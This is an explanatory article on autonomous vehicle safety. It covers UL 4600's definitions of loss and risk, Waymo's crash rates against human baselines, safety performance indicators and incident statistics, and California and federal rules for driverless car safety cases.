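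In the February 2025 talk, Koopman also asks how to handle a hazard that has a near-zero probability but would be catastrophic. For example, a faulty update that would kill 1,000 people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year adds only 0.001 expected deaths a year to the total. If the true probability is one in a thousand, it adds one expected death a year, and no developer has the data to tell those two probabilities apart. For this kind of hazard, a firm rule, such as never updating the whole fleet at once, is more useful than a risk estimate.

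### What counts as a loss

A hazard log can only include what the developer regards as a loss. Koopman and Widen argue that even UL 4600's definition of loss, the broadest of the three vehicle safety standards, is too narrow.

Besides the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of interference, Koopman and Widen cite robotaxis that dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and one that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. Some of their other examples involve cars with a human supervisor. One driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its maker had programmed it to, and another was in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles that resulted in 15 injuries and one death. They include these because the same failures could happen with nobody at the wheel.

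The list shows that these problems happen but not how often, because it doesn't include miles driven. Newer evidence has the same weakness. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents in Austin's public database from July 2023 to June 2026. That is a share of reported incidents, so it could rise just because crashes fell.

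Koopman and Widen propose these changes:

| Term | UL 4600 | Proposed definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | Harm to people, animals, property or the environment | Also damage to the vehicle itself and "negative societal externalities" |
| Risk | Probability and severity of a loss event | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, and how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
| Acceptable | Enough to achieve the overall risk set in the safety case | Meets all safety constraints |
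| Safety case | Covers a given use in a given environment | Covers a full set of safety constraints, with no built-in limit to one environment |

A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. It helps with hazards that are hard to quantify. For example, a design team can't easily rate the severity of delaying a fire engine by two minutes, because that depends on the fire. The team can instead adopt a rule that the car leaves the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision. The log entry then needs evidence that the car follows the rule.

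Patterns matter in the new definition of risk because a series of minor incidents can add up to something serious. Of the 74 fire department reports, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. This might mean that robotaxis put an unfair share of risk on a vulnerable community. But Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the Tenderloin also has some of the most emergency calls in the country. One would therefore expect more conflicts there even if robotaxis behaved the same everywhere.

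"Negative societal externalities" could include almost anything, even a slow car that annoys the people behind it, and the definition doesn't settle who counts as a stakeholder. Koopman and Widen present their proposal as the start of a discussion, but they still want to change the text of the standards, because a company trying to save money will choose the cheapest reading of a vague definition.

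Koopman has since extended the argument to cars with no identifiable defect. Car makers often define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) compares this to food that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible. In a 2026 essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. A regulator would find nothing specific to recall, yet the roads could be more dangerous than they are today.

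The essay's constraints therefore include driving as defensively as a competent commercial driver. Another is that robotaxis shouldn't make the overall transportation system more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer per passenger-mile than cars. A developer can test how defensively its robotaxis drive, but protecting the overall system seems more like a job for a city or a regulator, since one company has little control over how people choose to travel.

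### Whether a low crash rate is enough

Many people think this is too complicated, and that what matters is whether driverless cars hurt fewer people. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries per mile at about a tenth of the human rate. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, wrote in the New York Times that the data resembled a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works.

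Waymo's latest figures strengthen this case. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
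| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying number extends to about nine, and nine would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

The figures come from the company itself, but outside researchers have also found a large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported robotaxi crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor for a person to report. The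 study used about 50 million miles from 2021 through 2024, and Austin was the one city where Waymo did worse than people, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but the two results measure different kinds of crash, and Waymo probably had few driverless miles there before 2025.

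Koopman says Waymo's claims are overstated, partly because no company has driven enough to know its death rate. In another 2026 essay, *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman say the industry is still hundreds of millions of miles short. They are right that the data don't settle the death rate. Human drivers at the national average would cause about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's three or so serious crashes could in principle all have been fatal. It would be strange, though, if a car that avoids 95% of serious crashes were no better at avoiding deaths.

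In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) repeats the concern about software updates and adds that changes in the environment can also invalidate earlier miles. Updates are the main weakness of Slotkin's comparison, because a drug stays the same during a trial. But Waymo's advantage has lasted through years of updates. The Argument's estimate of one-tenth used data from 127 million miles, and the advantage is at least as large now that the mileage has more than doubled. That is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and releasing software works. It can't rule out one bad update that reaches every car on the same night, and it is very weak evidence about other companies.

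The human baseline is also debatable. Koopman thinks it's unfair to compare a new robotaxi with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo adjusts its baseline for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It keeps impaired drivers in because, it says, it wants to measure the effect on today's roads, which include those drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a sober, attentive driver in a modern car would be a better baseline for an engineer who wants to know whether the car drives well.

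Koopman's objection to arguments about blame applies less to these figures, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he describes a robotaxi that brakes so abruptly that people keep running into it. It crashes twice as often as a human driver but is never at fault. Such a car would do badly in Waymo's table. Rear-end collisions are one of Waymo's weaker categories, but the 88 with injuries are still a reduction of almost half from the 169 expected from human drivers.

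His strongest objection is still the one about who bears the risk. In his 2026 essay on "safe enough", Koopman gives an extreme example in which driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen, and Waymo's results for pedestrians and cyclists are evidence against it. But Waymo's table doesn't list children, road workers or firefighters separately, and it leaves out cases where a car ran a red light without hitting anyone.

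Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using its safety framework and safety case. It treats the crash record as a check afterward and doesn't claim that the record proves the cars safe enough. A developer has to work in that order because crash data don't exist until the cars are on the road.

The main disagreement is about what to do with a fleet that has few crashes but breaks another constraint. Koopman's approach makes such a fleet unacceptable, though he lets stakeholders set thresholds that are good enough rather than perfect. He also accepts that meeting the other constraints might at first mean saving fewer lives. Waymo's figures suggest that if human drivers made the same trips instead, each million miles that a regulator kept Waymo off the road would lead to roughly three more crashes with injuries. A regulator might still decide that blocked fire engines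 justify a pause, but it should count those injuries too.

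## Checking the safety case in service and by independent assessment

Koopman treats a safety case as unfinished at release, because only driving at scale can show how safe a driverless car is. But a developer must already be confident in the car to justify driving at that scale. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose that the developer may launch with less certainty than traditional safety engineering requires, provided it then monitors the cars more strictly.

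### Launching with uncertainty

The approach covers the thorough testing, rigorous engineering, learning from the road and open safety culture that Koopman and Wagner want a developer to show before launch. Even thorough testing leaves gaps. They imagine a developer that simulates 10 billion miles, builds the simulations from 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks them with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings. If there are 20 such events, about seven will be missing, and one of those seven will happen about every 14 million miles.

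Engineering rigor doesn't depend on mileage. For example, a developer shouldn't train and validate its software on the same data. It also shouldn't use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect established practice for ordinary software.

Once the cars are on the road, Koopman and Wagner expect the company to respond to every incident, including near misses, instead of waiting for several fatal crashes to reveal a trend. They also require the best estimate of the car's safety to be acceptable at launch, with only the uncertainty around that estimate remaining. Otherwise, a developer without a good safety culture could launch a poor car and promise that updates will fix it.

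Other road users bear the risk that the estimate is wrong without having been asked. That is a serious objection, though it applies to launching any car whose death rate nobody can measure beforehand. The approach at least requires the developer to admit the uncertainty. It also makes part of the safety case a promise about what the company will do later, so someone has to be able to check whether the company keeps it.

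### What makes a number a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 requires developers to include safety performance indicators (SPIs) in the safety case. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a 2021 post that credits the engineer Aaron Kane with much of the thinking, Koopman gives an SPI four parts:

- Metric: a value such as incidents per million kilometers, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs, or defects per thousand lines of code.
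- Evidence: the value comes from measurement, and not from a theoretical calculation.
- Threshold: a limit that turns the value into a "true" or "false."
- Claim: the statement in the safety case that is false if the value crosses the threshold.

A number that lacks any of these is an ordinary key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman's example is how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, but it may have little to do with crashes. Jerky cornering could be a sign of sloppy control. In that case a developer could turn smoothness into an SPI, but would first need a claim that depends on it and a defensible limit.

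His other example is a camera that misses 1% of the objects it should detect. The miss rate is clearly relevant to safety, but it isn't an SPI either, because nobody has set a limit for it. That limit depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. If the safety case relies on a lidar to catch what the camera misses, the developer also needs to measure how often both miss the same object.

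An SPI violation doesn't necessarily mean that a car should pull over. Some violations show up only in data from the whole fleet, and an individual car may not be able to do anything about them.

SPIs also cover more than crashes, which are lagging indicators because they show that something has already gone wrong. Leading indicators, such as unexpectedly frequent activations of a backup system, can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 doesn't allow a set of only lagging SPIs.

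### From a violation to an updated safety case

Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. The SPI limit is one entry into the buffer zone around a pedestrian per 10,000 km, but the fleet enters it three times as often. The claim is false as written, even if the cars haven't touched anyone.

The engineers then look for the cause. They might find that most intrusions happen outside restaurants with curbside tables, where waiters step backward into the street, and that the prediction software was trained mainly on people who face the road before they cross. The developer can retrain the software and, in the meantime, slow the cars down on those streets or keep them off those streets. It then adds a claim about people who step out backward, tests the retrained software against that claim, and counts intrusions near curbside tables separately from then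 on.

Sometimes a violation reveals an error in the safety argument even though the car is behaving safely. If engineers sized the buffer zone for a speed of 50 km/h and the cars pass the tables at 10 km/h, a smaller zone may be reasonable. But loosening a threshold is also the easiest way to get rid of a violation. A good test is whether the reason for the change would have persuaded the same engineers before the violation happened.

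Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen companies and German universities, wrote out the reasoning behind this loop as a separate safety argument. Their top claim is that the SPIs keep the safety case valid throughout the vehicle's life. It rests on three smaller claims: the developer defines the right SPIs, collects and analyzes violations in time, and responds adequately. The response can include grounding the whole fleet, and how urgently it is needed depends partly on fleet size.

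They then list eleven "challenge claims" against their own argument. One is that no set of SPIs can catch every problem on an open road. Another is that the response may come too late to prevent a loss. A developer also can't attach an SPI to every claim in a large safety case, and a claim can be false while its SPI still looks fine.

Their remedy is to monitor the SPIs with "meta-SPIs." One meta-SPI trips if a crash happens without a warning from any lower-level SPI, which means the developer was measuring the wrong things. This check is useful, but it only works after a loss. The paper has no data from a real fleet, so it doesn't show how often SPIs miss problems in practice.

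### One incident per 100 million kilometers

Koopman uses the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident doesn't prove the claim is false, since it could be the one the safety case allows. The developer has to look at the whole fleet's record to judge whether there have been too many incidents.

A fleet whose true incident rate equals the budget would average 0.5 incidents over 50 million km. If incidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is e^(−0.5) × 0.5^*k* / *k*!. The table compares this fleet with one whose true rate is five times the budget.

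| Incidents in 50 million km | Chance if the fleet is on budget | Chance at five times the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 8% |
| At least one | 39% | 92% |
| At least two | 9% | 71% |
| At least three | 1.4% | 46% |

A fleet whose true incident rate equals the budgeted one per 100 million km has a 39% chance of at least one incident in 50 million km. One incident over that distance is therefore weak evidence against the claim, even though it is twice the budgeted rate and would violate a crude threshold. Three or more would be hard to explain as bad luck and would call the claim into question.

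Waiting for three incidents is also risky, because a fleet with five times the budgeted incident rate would still have a more than 50% chance of recording fewer than three. A clean record doesn't prove much either. After 50 million km without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below six per 100 million km.

This is why Koopman and Wagner put so much weight on near misses. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every incident. A fleet on budget would then average ten near misses per million km, and a fleet twice as dangerous 20. A fleet on budget would reach 20 only about 0.3% of the time, so one million km of near-miss data could reveal a problem that 50 million km of incident data might not. This works only if near misses predict incidents. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 highly recommends that developers compare the predictions of leading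 indicators with what later happens.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, but a single faulty update could cause three in one night. The 1.4% applies only to a single SPI that the developer checks once, at a distance chosen in advance. With 100 such SPIs, one or two would probably reach three incidents by chance even if every claim were true.

The cause of an incident can matter more than the number of incidents. If a fleet's only incident in 50 million km happened because its cars can't detect people in wheelchairs, the fleet may still have had no more incidents than its safety case allows, but the claim that the cars detect pedestrians is false.

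### After a software update or in a new city

Koopman and Wagner think developers probably couldn't afford to repeat a full road-testing campaign for every update. A developer therefore has to argue which of its old evidence still applies. A change to the door locks probably doesn't invalidate the braking tests. The effects of retraining a detector are harder to judge because engineers can't read its design to see what has changed, so the developer has to recheck every claim that relies on detection.

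According to Ratiu and colleagues, clause 14.6.2 of UL 4600 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates, and one of its prompt elements requires them to consider whether the SPIs need to change too. The standard also requires developers to record which version of the item each piece of SPI data came from.

That record matters because a bad version can go unnoticed in the totals. Suppose the 50 million km in the example came from five software versions that drove 10 million km each. A version on budget would average 0.1 incidents over that distance, and a version ten times as dangerous would have a 37% chance of having no incidents. The developer would probably release the next update before it could tell the two apart. For rare incidents, a developer has to rely on tests before release and leading indicators afterward. It can limit the damage by sending each update to a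 few cars first.

A new city has different streets, even if the software is the same. Evidence about the brakes probably still applies if the hills and weather are similar, but evidence about how pedestrians behave or what emergency vehicles look like may not. The developer should also count the new city separately, because if its first million kilometers are combined into a fleet total of 50 million, even a large local problem may barely change the average.

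### Who checks the safety case

UL 4600 requires a self-assessment, in which the development team examines its own safety case, and an independent assessment by people at arm's length from the team.

The second edition of UL 4600 gave the independent assessor a larger role. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021, describes the older rule, under which the development team judged the technical substance and the independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. In March 2022, on the blog where he later announced *The UL 4600 Guidebook*, Koopman explained that the assessor now examines the technical substance as well.

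Under the old rule, an assessor could confirm that a claim about detecting tire tread had a test report attached. Under the new one, the assessor should also ask whether the tests used real tread on fresh asphalt, and whether the car detects tread from far enough away for its speed.

The assessor may still be an employee of the developer. An employee can see confidential designs without a contract and may know the technology better than an outsider, and small companies may find this arrangement cheaper. But an employee may be reluctant to block a launch that the whole company is waiting for. Mobility Engineering reported in 2020 that Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body, such as TÜV, Intertek or Lloyd's Register.

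Outside assessors have a conflict of interest too, because the developer chooses and pays them. A company that dislikes one assessor's questions can look for another. Whether an assessor is internal or external, it helps to know who can dismiss them and whether senior managers see the objections that the development team didn't resolve.

### What the public finds out

A developer doesn't have to publish its safety case, or show it to anyone outside the company unless it hires an outside assessor. It also doesn't have to announce that it conforms to UL 4600, and it gets no special certificate for conforming. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room."

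There are good reasons not to publish a whole safety case, since it can reveal how a company's technology works and the evidence behind it may run to thousands of documents. A certificate could encourage companies to treat safety as finished. Nat Beuse of Uber ATG told Mobility Engineering that a safety case is an ongoing process and that people are too quick to ask for a stamp.

Those reasons don't justify a company's silence about whether it conforms. Outsiders currently can't tell a company that conforms without announcing it from one that has never tried. According to Koopman's FAQ, the assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but leaves out the contents of the safety case, so a company could publish the report and the assessor's name without revealing its designs.

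### Whether conformance should stay voluntary

Koopman has become a critic of leaving safety to the industry. In *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations*, he accuses companies of trying to avoid both regulation and their own industry's safety standards. He predicts that this will fail in the long term, as it has in other industries.

Koopman's May 2025 post *Adapting ANSI/UL 4600 Into A Self-Driving Regulatory Standard* discusses how to make the standard "objective and repeatable" for regulators. UL 4600 needs adapting because it leaves so much to judgment that two competent assessors could disagree about the same safety case. A company can tolerate such disagreement, but a regulator that refuses a permit has to be able to defend its decision.

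California now requires a safety case, but it does not have to conform to UL 4600. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalized the rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a developer that wants a deployment permit to describe its safety case and the evidence for it. The description must cover malfunctions, the limits of the technology, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations.

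California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single standard covers automated driving, so developers must explain which standards and methods they used. The DMV also expects them to keep refining the safety case throughout the system's life. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that, during the rulemaking, commenters objected that the DMV was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case. The DMV rejected the objection.

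| | UL 4600 | California's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, for a permit |
| Who reviews the safety case? | An independent assessor, who may be an employee | The DMV, which may consult outside experts |
| What does the reviewer see? | The safety case itself | A description of the safety case and its evidence |
| What happens after a change? | The developer works out which evidence still applies | For certain changes, an updated description and more test miles |

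California's reviewer, the DMV, is more independent but sees less, and the required test mileage doesn't make up for that. A company with ordinary cars needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can launch a driverless service, and 25,000 more for certain later changes, such as new days of operation. At one incident per 100 million km, a car would average 0.0016 incidents over 100,000 miles. The mileage can reveal frequent problems, but the DMV depends on the safety case for rare ones. It also has to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk," since the rules don't define the term.

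The DMV's rules also let it revoke a permit after launch if a vehicle poses an "imminent hazard." Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported in November that the DMV had used the same phrase when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, even though Waymo's overall injury rate is far below that of human drivers. A developer might impose this kind of restriction on itself after an SPI violation. UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to tell the public whether its indicators had already shown a problem.

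Federal rules are weaker. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments for almost a decade, but Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them. The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes a House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, that would require manufacturers to submit safety cases. The bill would also override state laws on vehicle design, which could affect parts of California's rules.

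NHTSA is considering a different approach. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a plan to assess automated driving with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests, along with metrics to predict and track safety. Such tests would be easier to enforce than a safety case and would give every company the same minimum standard. But a developer can prepare for a known test, and its cars could pass and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to include.
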